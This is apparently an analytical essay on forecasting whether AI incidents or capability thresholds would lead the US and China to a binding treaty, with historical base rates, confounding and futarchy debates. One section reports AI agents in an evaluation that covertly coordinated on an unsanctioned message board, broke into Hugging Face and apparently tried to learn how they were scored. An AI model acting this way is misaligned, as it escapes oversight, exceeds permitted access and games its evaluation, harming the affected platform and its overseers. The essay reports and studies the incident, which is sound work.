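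Good results on a benchmark can also come from methods that wouldn't work on treaties. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* cites the benchmark's managers, who found that when they showed market prices to GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and 26 of its 122 answers were exact copies. Questions about a treaty after an AI incident usually have no market price to copy. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent news improved models' forecasts in some subjects and worsened them in others, partly because the models overweighted rumours and strayed from the question's definitions. Both faults would be serious in the days after a disaster, when rumours of talks would be common and the answer could depend on what counts as a binding limit.

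The subject may be unusually hard to forecast. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some specialists have predicted AI's technical progress well but its politics badly. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, for example, was roughly right about the technology but wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026. Nardo lists the public's response to warning shots and the choice between negotiation and a race among the questions that nobody can answer by extending a trend line. Alexander is less impressed by the technical forecasts, because in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Forecasts of a capability threshold can therefore be as wrong as forecasts of the political response.

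The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. This is one way around the shortage of cases in which a question's condition is met, because researchers can replay the same position as often as they like, and even a rare event can occur hundreds of times. Good results would show that a model can handle conditional questions, but its forecast of how the US and Chinese governments would respond to an AI disaster would still depend on the few real cases in which governments have faced something similar.

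## What states did after earlier disasters and after the 2026 AI incidents

Governments have had only a few months to respond to the first serious AI incidents, so forecasters must take base rates from other technologies. After earlier disasters, states sometimes agreed within a year to warn each other about future ones, but they rarely accepted limits on the activity that had caused the harm. The United States and China have so far followed the same pattern with AI.

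### How a crisis could help or hinder an agreement

The idea that crises make agreements possible comes mainly from research on domestic politics. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that major changes need a "policy window", a moment when officials have noticed a problem, a workable proposal exists and the politics are favourable. Windows are short, so specialists who start drafting after a disaster are often too late. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examined the "focusing events" that can open a window. These events are sudden, rare and harmful, and the public learns of them at about the same time as officials do, so governments find it hard to play them down.

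A treaty needs at least two countries to be politically ready to act at the same time, and a proposal that suits both. Having a proposal ready can save years. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states adopted two conventions, one on notifying each other of nuclear accidents and one on helping afterwards. The drafters could start from guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published in 1984 and 1985.

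The opposing view is that a crisis pushes rivals further apart. The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 showed every government what an atomic weapon could do, and within two weeks Stalin set up a special committee to speed up work on a Soviet bomb. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in June 1946, but the two countries could not agree on whether inspections or American disarmament should come first. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

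Governments can also hide an accident or blame it on someone else. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the military cause only in 1992. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. Each government blamed the other's pilot, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days.

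Each view probably fits some crises better than others. An unintended danger that threatens both sides, such as drifting radiation, gives them a common interest. A new weapon that only one side has gives the other a reason to catch up. An AI incident could look like either, depending on whether governments saw a system nobody controlled or a capability their rival had and they lacked.

### Seven earlier crises

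The table lists seven crises that people might compare with an AI disaster. Six were accidents, confrontations or epidemics. The seventh, Hiroshima, is the closest match to a capability threshold because it was the first use of a new kind of weapon. Times run from the start of each crisis, except for Covid-19, where they run from the World Health Organization's declaration of an emergency.

| Crisis | First international response | Time taken | Binding limit on the activity within ten years? |
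|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | UN commission to negotiate controls on atomic energy | Under 6 months | No |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline between Washington and Moscow | 8 months | Yes, a ban on most nuclear tests after 9 months |
| Bhopal gas leak, December 1984 | Labour convention on major industrial accidents | 8½ years | No |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance | 5 months | No |
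| Hainan aircraft collision, April 2001 | Telephone link between the two defence ministries | Almost 7 years | No |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | Voluntary IAEA action plan on nuclear safety | 6 months | No |
| Covid-19, January 2020 | Amended International Health Regulations | 4 years 4 months | Not so far |

The only case counted as a yes, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, is debatable. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but it did not limit the missiles that had caused the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground. Negotiators had also been working on a test ban since 1958, partly because fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in March 1954 had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and led to growing calls for a ban. The treaty therefore came either nine months after the crisis or more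 than nine years after the fallout accident, depending on which event a forecaster treats as the trigger.

After Chernobyl, states eventually adopted a treaty on reactor safety, the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety. It requires members to regulate their nuclear plants and submit reports for other members to review, but it leaves the detailed standards to each country. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed adding stricter reactor design requirements. Several nuclear powers objected, and the members settled for a non-binding declaration in February 2015. A government can impose limits at home much faster than it can negotiate a treaty. Germany decided within months of the Fukushima accident to close all its reactors.

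A disaster's severity alone evidently does not produce a quick or strict treaty. The 1984 Bhopal leak killed thousands of people, but the resulting labour convention came only in 1993, and few states ratified it. It requires those states to make operators of dangerous sites assess hazards and plan for emergencies. Covid-19 killed millions and affected every country, and the response was still slow. Governments amended international health regulations in 2024, and the United States rejected the amendments the next year. Governments adopted a separate pandemic agreement in May 2025, but it could not open for signature without an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens, which they left for later.

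### Warnings are easier to agree on than limits

The fastest legally binding agreements in the table, apart from the test ban, were about communication. These are easier to agree on because a hotline costs little and neither side has to give up a weapon or a lead. Each country also benefits from hearing about the other's accidents. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union said nothing in public for two days, until after monitors at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Its neighbours wanted earlier warning of any future accident, and Moscow could promise that without closing any reactors.

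A limit is harder because each side has to believe the other is keeping to it. That usually requires inspections, and inspectors may learn other secrets. The country that is ahead also loses more from a limit than the one behind.

Even a working hotline may not help. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary.

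It is unclear whether a hotline makes a later limit more likely. Officials who talk regularly may come to trust each other enough to negotiate a harder agreement, and the test ban came less than two months after the Cold War hotline. But a hotline also lets leaders show the public that they have responded, which reduces the pressure on them to do more. The nuclear notification convention has been in force since 1986 and has never led to a cap on reactors. Forecasters should therefore not count an agreement to communicate as a fixed amount of progress toward a treaty.

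### A rough base rate

If the test ban counts, one of the seven crises led to a binding limit within three years, a rate of 14%. The rate is the same with a ten-year window, although that window doesn't close for Covid-19 until January 2030.

With so few cases, chance could make the observed rate very different from the true one. For one success in seven cases, the standard 95% confidence interval is 0.4% to 58%. That calculation also assumes a random sample of comparable crises, but these cases aren't random because they are the ones people remember.

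Small changes to the list or the definition matter as much as chance does.

| Choice | Cases with a qualifying agreement within three years | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Binding limit on the activity | 1 of 7 | 14% |
| The same, but without counting the test ban | 0 of 7 | 0% |
| Any binding agreement about the danger, including notification | 2 of 7 | 29% |
| Binding limit, only crises between the two leading military rivals | 1 of 3 | 33% |
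| Binding limit, with three more successes added | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Binding limit, with three more failures added | 1 of 10 | 10% |

The "rivals" row keeps Hiroshima, Cuba and Hainan. Three of the added cases are successes. The *Titanic* sank in April 1912, and 21 months later a conference in London agreed that ships must not carry more people than their lifeboats could hold. In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and eight months later states agreed to ban the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, and in September 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals responsible. The added failures are the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010 and the West African Ebola epidemic that began in 2014, none of which led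 to a new treaty limiting the activity within three years.

Either list of ten is defensible, though they differ by a factor of four. The list with more failures is probably more accurate, because disasters that led to no binding limits are more common than historians' examples suggest.

An AI disaster is also probably less likely to lead to binding limits than the average case on these lists. Countries that agreed on lifeboats gave up no military advantage. The test ban had been under negotiation for years when the Cuban crisis made leaders want it, whereas the United States and China have no draft treaty on AI limits to sign. Adjusting for these differences is guesswork, but it gives a chance of 5% to 10% within three years, about what the workshop's and Guest's forecasts imply. The match is mildly reassuring, but the two estimates are not independent, because Guest knew the history of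 arms control.

The table also leaves out quiet periods, so it gives only one of the two numbers needed for a conditional gap. States have agreed to binding limits without a disaster. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned military bases and nuclear explosions on a continent where no such disaster had happened, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had put one there. To estimate P(T|not I), a forecaster would also have to count all the years and technologies in which nothing went wrong and no treaty appeared, and there is no obvious way to list them.

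### Why counting back from treaties inflates the rate

A tempting way to build a base rate is to start with well-known treaties and look for the disaster before each one. Almost every treaty has one if the search goes back far enough, which makes crises look very effective. But this method estimates P(I|T), the chance that an incident came before a treaty. The forecast needs P(T|I), the chance that a treaty follows an incident. Bayes' rule connects them:

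P(T|I) = P(I|T) × P(T) / P(I)

In the earlier example with a 40% chance of an incident, 8 of the 11 futures with a treaty also had an incident, so P(I|T) is 73%. But only 8 of the 40 futures with an incident had a treaty, so P(T|I) is 20%. Someone who studied only the treaties would find that most came with an incident, and could easily put the chance of a treaty after the next incident far too high.

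A milder version of the error occurs when a list includes some failures but misses many others. Suppose 100 serious crises have occurred and 10 led to binding limits. Historians know all 10 because the treaties still exist, but remember only 15 of the other 90. Their list has 25 cases and a success rate of 40%, four times the true rate. The Sverdlovsk leak is a real example of a failure that a list could have missed, because for 13 years anyone who believed the official account would have left it out.

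The remedy is to choose the crises before looking at what followed. An analyst could list every industrial accident since 1950 that killed at least 100 people and check whether a treaty followed each one within three years. Most would be mine explosions, ferry sinkings and factory fires that diplomats never discussed, so the share followed by a treaty would be close to zero. The list would be unbiased, but few of its events would have frightened governments the way a major AI accident might. Narrowing it requires judging which disasters are similar enough to an AI accident, which is hard to do fairly once the outcomes are known.

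### From the July break-in to the September summit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In November, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that California had sued the company over it.

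It was a weak focusing event by Birkland's standard. It was sudden and rare, but it killed nobody, and much of what made it alarming became public only with METR's report.

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter was about AI systems that speed up AI research, so it was a response to an approaching capability threshold at least as much as to a security failure. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Axios later reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the call.

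China's president, Xi Jinping, was due to make a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. By mid-September, concerns about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, focused on a channel for AI incidents when he met Chinese officials the weekend before, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Americans proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security.

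President Donald Trump was less interested in restrictions. On September 24 he said that "super intelligence", or SI, his administration's name for AI, would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quoted the remark and cited a Bloomberg report that he expected no moves towards guardrails at the summit.

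Late on September 25, after the leaders' summit, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a regular US–China dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. China confirmed both the next day. Earlier on September 25, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) had said that the summit ended "without a formal AI agreement". A judge who settled a forecasting question about a US–China AI dialogue that evening, a few hours before the fact sheet came out, would have settled it incorrectly.

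*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two governments' slightly different descriptions of the same arrangement. The American text refers to an "SI Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text refers to an "AI Dialogue", with the exchange "in November 2026". In both, the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither text contains a limit. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, went a little further and said that the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026), but this is an aim with no stated obligation.

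Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet did not define an incident, and Berkowitz found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The nuclear notification convention, by comparison, covers accidents whose radiation could affect another state's safety and lists the information that the affected country must provide. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, also put a limit on the talks, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

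### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent had said in a speech on November 10 that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, according to the same article, Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

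After the meeting, Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports the interview and Trump's statement the same day that he opposed, and would not allow, strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology.

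On November 20, Bessent gave a more specific account, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he considered the agreement one of the trip's main achievements.

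The Chinese account reports less agreement on AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It mentions no agreed guardrails and no understanding about military AI, although it does report an agreement to draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries.

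| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Channel for incidents (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Guardrails (November) | Agreed in principle, undefined | Not mentioned |
| Human control of military AI (November) | Agreed | Xi urges human control of AI in general |

China may have accepted the understanding and left it out of a short press report. But a forecasting site that requires confirmation from both governments could not resolve a question based on Bessent's interview alone. On November 28, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

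The idea was not new either. In November 2024, 20 months before the break-in, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more kinds of military action, but "involved" is weaker than "control", since a person who approves an AI's list of targets in a few seconds is involved.

Trump and Xi expect to meet once more this year, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, the main issues left for that meeting are tariff cuts and the trade truce.

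### How different questions would settle

Whether these events count as evidence depends first on each question's trigger. Based on reports so far, the break-in would not meet Manifold's threshold of $1 billion in combined deaths and damage. Nor would it meet the model question's trigger, because nobody died and the question covers only events from 2027 onwards. The AI Pathways workshop's "moderate catastrophe" requires a senior official to express concern in public about a disaster, and judges could disagree about whether a break-in without casualties was a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's power-seeking question counts hacking as a qualifying behaviour, so the answer would depend on whether OpenAI then tried to disable or destroy the system.

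If a question had instead used a trigger that the break-in clearly met, such as "AI agents break into another organisation's computers without their developer's permission", the outcomes below would have the following status on December 5, 2026.

| Outcome | Window | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments announce a dialogue on AI | Six months from the break-in | Yes |
| Both governments announce an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents | Six months from the break-in | Yes |
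| The US president says that the two countries agree on AI guardrails | Six months from the break-in | Yes |
| Both governments' official accounts report agreed guardrails | Six months from the break-in | Open |
| The two countries publish a joint text on human control of military AI | Six months from the break-in | Open |
| Both countries sign a treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development | End of 2026 | Open, but very likely no |
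| Both countries sign binding limits on AI development | Three years from the break-in | Open until July 2029 |

A forecaster who had given every outcome in the table a 90% chance would have scored very well on the first three but would be on course to score very badly on the treaty due by the end of 2026. One who had given every outcome 5% would have the opposite record. Neither would have learned much about how governments respond to AI incidents, because the wording of the questions decided most of the scores.

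The third and fourth outcomes differ only in whose statements count. An American president has reasons to present a friendly meeting as a success, and a Chinese state news agency has reasons to emphasise its own leader's proposals. Requiring matching statements from both governments would filter out some of this bias, but it would also miss a real understanding that one side preferred to keep quiet.

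The Shenzhen understanding does not appear to be legally binding. Leaders can sometimes bind their states by speaking, but only if they intend to create a legal obligation, and neither the American nor the Chinese account describes one. Even if the understanding were binding, it would restrict how armed forces use AI, not what developers build, so it would not count under the model question. A written version might count under a broader question about "binding limits on AI use".

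A forecast conditioned on a capability threshold can also resolve yes because of events that were already planned. Anthropic declared on November 10 that it had met its threshold for automated research, and Trump described agreed guardrails nine days later. A question linking the two would have resolved yes almost immediately, even though the meeting had been scheduled long before the declaration.

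### How much one unfinished case proves

The absence of a treaty by December 2026 is little evidence that states won't sign one later. If successful negotiations take as long as Guest expects, the chance of finishing within five months is far below one in a million, so even forecasters who expect a treaty would have predicted none so far.

Waiting until July 2029 would help only slightly. Suppose someone is equally unsure between two views: that an incident like this leads to a treaty within three years 10% of the time, and that it does so 40% of the time. If no treaty appears by the deadline, the probability of the more optimistic view falls from 50% to 40%:

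0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40%

If a treaty appears, the same calculation raises the estimate to 80%. A treaty would change more minds because it would be the more surprising result, but one case would still leave much doubt.

The dialogue is weak evidence that warning shots prompt states to act, because the two governments agreed to new talks on AI safety two months before the break-in. They did so at a summit in Beijing in May, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. A research centre at Fudan University (2026) wrote later that month that the meeting had helped bring AI into the two countries' strategic dialogue. The break-in also did not determine when the leaders met. At a state dinner on May 14, Trump invited Xi to the White House for September 24, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), which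 already expected four meetings between them during the year.

Trade also gave both sides reasons to agree on something. The September discussions of AI were part of consultations on economic and trade issues, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the Washington summit, the leaders extended a trade truce by two months and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, as the Associated Press reported in *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). An incident channel for AI fits easily into such a package, and the two sides might have agreed to one even in a year without incidents.

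The break-in is still more likely to have led to the channel than to the dialogue. American officials pressed for the channel in September, when agents escaping their developer's control had become a familiar subject, and its purpose matches that problem. But in the same week that Trump spoke of guardrails, his government's chip restrictions made it harder for China to obtain the hardware for advanced AI, and Bessent said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. People can cite that week's events as evidence either that crises bring rivals together or that they intensify competition.

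## Whether an incident would cause a treaty or only accompany it

The break-in of July 2026 may have led the United States and China to agree on a channel for AI incidents, or the talks they had already planned may have produced one anyway. Conditional forecasts have the same ambiguity. Someone who thinks a treaty is more likely if an incident occurs may believe that incidents cause treaties, or only that the two tend to occur under the same conditions.

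Statisticians separate these beliefs with a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(T|I), the ordinary conditional forecast, is the share of possible futures with an incident that also have a treaty. P(T|do(I)) is the share of all possible futures that would have a treaty if an incident were made to happen in each one, with everything before it unchanged. The effect of an incident is P(T|do(I)) minus P(T|do(not I)). This equals the conditional gap, P(T|I) minus P(T|not I), only if futures with and without incidents are alike in everything else that affects treaties.

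### A gap with no effect behind it

Suppose AI progress has a 50% chance of being fast. The chance of an incident is 60% if progress is fast and 20% if it is slow. The chance of a treaty is 20% if progress is fast and 5% if it is slow, whether or not an incident occurs. Out of 1,000 futures, the expected numbers are as follows.

| Kind of future | Futures | Treaties | Chance of a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
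| Fast progress, incident | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Fast progress, no incident | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Slow progress, incident | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Slow progress, no incident | 400 | 20 | 5% |

States sign a treaty in 65 of the 400 futures with an incident, so P(T|I) is 16.25%. They sign one in 60 of the 600 futures without an incident, so P(T|not I) is 10%. The conditional gap is 6.25 percentage points, although incidents don't affect what governments do. It arises because progress is fast in 75% of the futures with an incident and in only a third of the others. If an incident happened in all 1,000 futures, or in none, states would still sign a treaty in 125 of them, or 12.5%.

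Scoring would not expose the problem, because both conditional forecasts are correct. A forecaster who believed all the numbers in the table would get the best expected score by reporting 16.25% and 10%.

A confounder, meaning a third factor that affects both the trigger and the outcome, can also hide a real effect. Suppose relations between the United States and China are equally likely to be hostile or friendly, and the chance of an incident is 60% if they are hostile and 20% if they are friendly. An incident raises the chance of a treaty by 5 percentage points either way, from 2% to 7% if relations are hostile and from 14% to 19% if they are friendly. The conditional forecast of a treaty is then 10% both with and without an incident, so a reader might conclude that incidents don't matter.

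### Confounders in treaty forecasts

Fast AI progress probably widens the gap. Developers release more capable systems with less testing, which makes accidents more likely, and governments have more reason to want limits. The effect on governments is less certain than the effect on accidents. If governments responded mainly by racing each other, fast progress would make treaties less likely and narrow the gap.

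Hostility between Washington and Beijing narrows the gap, as in the example above, and could make it negative. Two governments that expect a conflict are likely to put AI into their armed forces sooner and share fewer warnings about its failures. That makes accidents more likely at a time when a treaty is less likely.

Disclosure rules matter because an incident can trigger a forecast question only if people find out about it. More accidents become public where the law requires developers to report them, and a government that passed such a law is probably more willing than most to accept international limits. In a more secretive world, the same accidents would stay hidden and judges would record "no incident". Both tendencies widen the gap between the probability of a treaty given an incident and the probability given none. Strict rules could also make developers more careful, which would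 partly offset this effect.

Causation can run in reverse if treaty talks affect whether the trigger occurs. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) gives a similar case from climate policy. A prediction market might give a higher probability of rising emissions if states adopt a climate treaty, only because rising emissions frighten voters into demanding one. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about Covid-19. A forecaster who was sure that mask mandates save lives could still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments are most likely to impose mandates when many people are dying.

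Officials who are close to a treaty and need public support may call an ordinary software failure an AI incident, which widens the gap. Officials afraid of upsetting the talks may call a serious incident a technical fault, which narrows it. This risk is greatest when the trigger depends on what officials say, as the AI Pathways workshop's "moderate catastrophe" does. A death count is harder to influence, although governments can still dispute whether AI was responsible.

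Some of these factors widen a published gap and others narrow it, so readers cannot correct the gap by always reducing it. The workshop's forecasts of American compute restrictions had a gap of 20 points. Relations with China probably matter less to a domestic law than to a treaty, so that gap is more likely to be too wide than too narrow.

### Why capability thresholds are harder to interpret

Accidents depend partly on luck. Two worlds with equally advanced AI can differ because an engineer noticed a fault in one and missed it in the other, and comparing them would reveal something about the effect of an accident. Capability thresholds depend much less on luck, because reaching one early is almost the same as making fast progress.

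Suppose developers have a 90% chance of reaching a threshold if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow, and the chance of a treaty is again 20% if progress is fast and 5% if it is slow. The probability of a treaty is then 18.5% if developers reach the threshold and 6.5% if they don't. This 12-point gap is nearly twice as wide as the one for incidents, even though reaching the threshold has no effect on whether states sign a treaty.

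It is also unclear what "the effect of a capability threshold" means. Today's world with AI that can replace a laboratory's research staff is harder to imagine than today's world with one more plane crash, because people have to decide how the AI got there and whether developers, armies and voters had years to get used to its predecessors. It is easier to answer the narrower question of what governments would do if a developer announced tomorrow that it had already built such a system.

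### The debate over decision markets

People who want to use prediction markets to make decisions have argued about this problem for years. Under Hanson's "futarchy" proposal, governments would adopt the policies that traders in conditional markets expect to have the best results. A company's board could decide whether to dismiss its chief executive the same way, by comparing the share price that traders expect in each case. The slides for *Conditional Markets*, an early talk by Hanson, compare the chance of war if the United States moves troops with the chance if it doesn't, and list "decision selection bias" among the potential problems.

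*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, LessWrong, 2015) illustrates the problem with a market that American voters use to learn whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would make a North Korean nuclear attack more likely. There are seven equally likely states of the world, and two of them end in an attack whoever wins. Clinton wins in three of the seven and Bush in four, and each wins in one of the two that end in an attack. The market therefore shows a 33% chance of an attack if Clinton wins and 25% if Bush does, although the true figure is 2/7, or about 29%, for either choice. The confounder is whether Kim Jong-un stays in power, which affects both the election and the risk of an attack.

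Anders_H recommends testing any method by assuming there is no effect and seeing whether the method gives zero. Conditional forecasts of AI treaties fail this test in the fast-progress example.

Dynomight applied the argument to a real play-money market from 2022. Its prices implied an 18% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and 5.4% if it did not. The obvious reason for the gap is that NATO and Russian aircraft might have clashed. A declaration would also have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and such leaders might have taken other risks. An AI incident could likewise reveal information, for instance that developers' safeguards were weaker than governments believed.

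Dynomight later added a puzzle about two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders bet on both coins and learn the truth about coin B a day before the market closes. The organiser then flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 for heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin. Traders should pay far more than 59 cents for coin B, because if it turns out to always land tails, its price collapses and they get their money back. When a Manifold user tried this, coin B rose to about 90%, according to the site's newsletter in *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. The newsletter still compared the flaw to gerrymandering, a serious problem that careful design can reduce.

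In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that the coin prices were badly biased, but blamed the order of events. Traders set a price, then new information appears, and someone uses that information to make a decision. He advised people designing such markets to avoid this sequence.

Hanson's diagnosis applies to treaty markets, although the coin puzzle itself does not carry over directly, because no price determines whether an AI incident happens. Traders set their prices today, people gradually learn whether AI progress is fast, and the chance of an incident depends on how fast it is. If everyone already knew the pace of progress, both conditional prices would be 20% or both would be 5%, and the false gap would disappear. But an incident may be years away, which leaves plenty of time for new information to appear first.

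### Replies that need someone to choose

Most of the defenders' solutions change how somebody makes the decision. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* recommends letting the market decide directly, or letting the decision-makers trade so that prices include what they know. It also recommends measuring prices over a short, announced period just before the decision. A board can do all of this when considering whether to dismiss a chief executive. But nobody decides that an AI accident will happen, so there is no decision-maker who could trade and no decision date to announce. Trades by AI developers' staff would help a little, because the staff know more than outsiders about the pace of progress and the quality of safeguards.

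Randomising the decision is the most reliable solution. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On a 1 to 19, the organiser refunds all bets and decides however they like. On a 20, the bets count and the organiser decides by coin flip. Because the decision is random whenever bets count, traders have to bet on the decision's effect. Hanson's less demanding version would reject 5% of approved proposals at random, though this mainly corrects the forecast for what happens without the proposal.

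*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a LessWrong post, proposes letting the bets count only 0.1% of the time. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for.) Traders would need much larger rewards to take part, but the sponsor would rarely have to pay them. A $10 million subsidy with a 0.1% chance of being needed costs $10,000 on average, and the post predicts that insurers would cover the subsidy for slightly more than that.

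One commenter pointed out that the method works only if the person making the decision agrees to randomize it. Someone worried that Apple might sue them cannot make Apple decide at random. This rules out the method for AI incidents, because no government would let a random draw decide whether to cause a fatal accident. A developer could choose at random when to announce that it had reached a capability threshold, but that would test the effect of the announcement rather than of the capability. It would also mean hiding an important fact from governments for the sake of a forecast.

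Alexander suggests a method without randomisation in *Mantic Monday* (2026). In his example, the Democrats' policies would raise national output by 3 percentage points more than the Republicans', whether or not anyone strikes oil, but an oil strike would help the Republicans win. Ordinary conditional markets would put the Democrats' advantage at only about 1.4 points. Alexander would add a second set of markets on what the conditional prices will be the day before the election. Traders will know about the oil by then, so the difference between the predicted prices is the correct 3 points.

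No one can know in advance which day will be the last before an accident. A site could instead pick an arbitrary date, such as January 1, 2028, and ask what the conditional prices for later incidents will be on that day. If the pace of progress was clear by then, both predictions would average 12.5% in the fast-progress example, and the false gap would disappear. Changes after that date could still distort the result. The site would also need people to trade on the future prices of markets that hardly anyone uses now.

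### Estimating the effect without choosing the incident

If forecasters know what the confounder is, they can give separate forecasts for each of its values and average them:

P(T|do(I)) = P(fast) × P(T|I and fast) + P(slow) × P(T|I and slow)

In the example, this is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%, which is the correct answer. The ordinary conditional forecast is higher because it weights fast progress at 75%, its share of the futures with an incident, instead of 50%.

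This becomes laborious with several confounders. Four confounders with two values each make 16 combinations, so forecasters would have to answer 32 conditional questions, half with an incident and half without. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* calls the method impractical for markets for this reason, and because traders may disagree about which confounders matter and experts may change their minds before the contract ends. A commenter replied that fewer questions could be enough if most of the confounders are unrelated. A panel could manage two or three confounders, since nobody would need to trade or settle every combination.

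To estimate whether an incident would cause a treaty, forecasters should control only for conditions that existed before the incident. Relations between Washington and Beijing a month before the incident are a confounder, but relations a month afterwards partly reflect the incident itself. Forecasters should not control for public alarm after the incident, because alarm is the main way an incident could lead to a treaty.

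Dynomight discusses Hanson's idea for an election market that counts only if the vote is so close that chance practically decides the winner. Forecasters could similarly compare an AI disaster with a near miss. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a regional power grid in winter. If the night is mild, nobody dies, but if it is freezing, 200 people do. Forecasters could estimate the chance of a treaty in each case. The weather has nothing to do with the pace of AI progress or with relations between governments, so any difference between the estimates would come from the deaths.

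Comparing a disaster with a near miss would show the effect of the harm, not of the whole incident, because a near miss such as a blackout without deaths could also frighten governments. Real near misses are harder to use than invented ones. Developers can keep them secret more easily than fatal accidents, so the known cases come disproportionately from countries with strong disclosure rules. Countries with good emergency services also turn more of their failures into near misses, and they may differ in their attitude to treaties, so more than chance separates near misses from disasters.

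A simpler approach is to ask experts about the effect directly. Karger and colleagues recommend asking what would happen if a policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same, so that forecasters don't have to consider why a government adopted it. An equivalent question for treaties would be: "Suppose an AI system crashes an airliner tomorrow, killing 150 people, and the world is otherwise exactly as it is today. What is the chance of a binding treaty within three years?"

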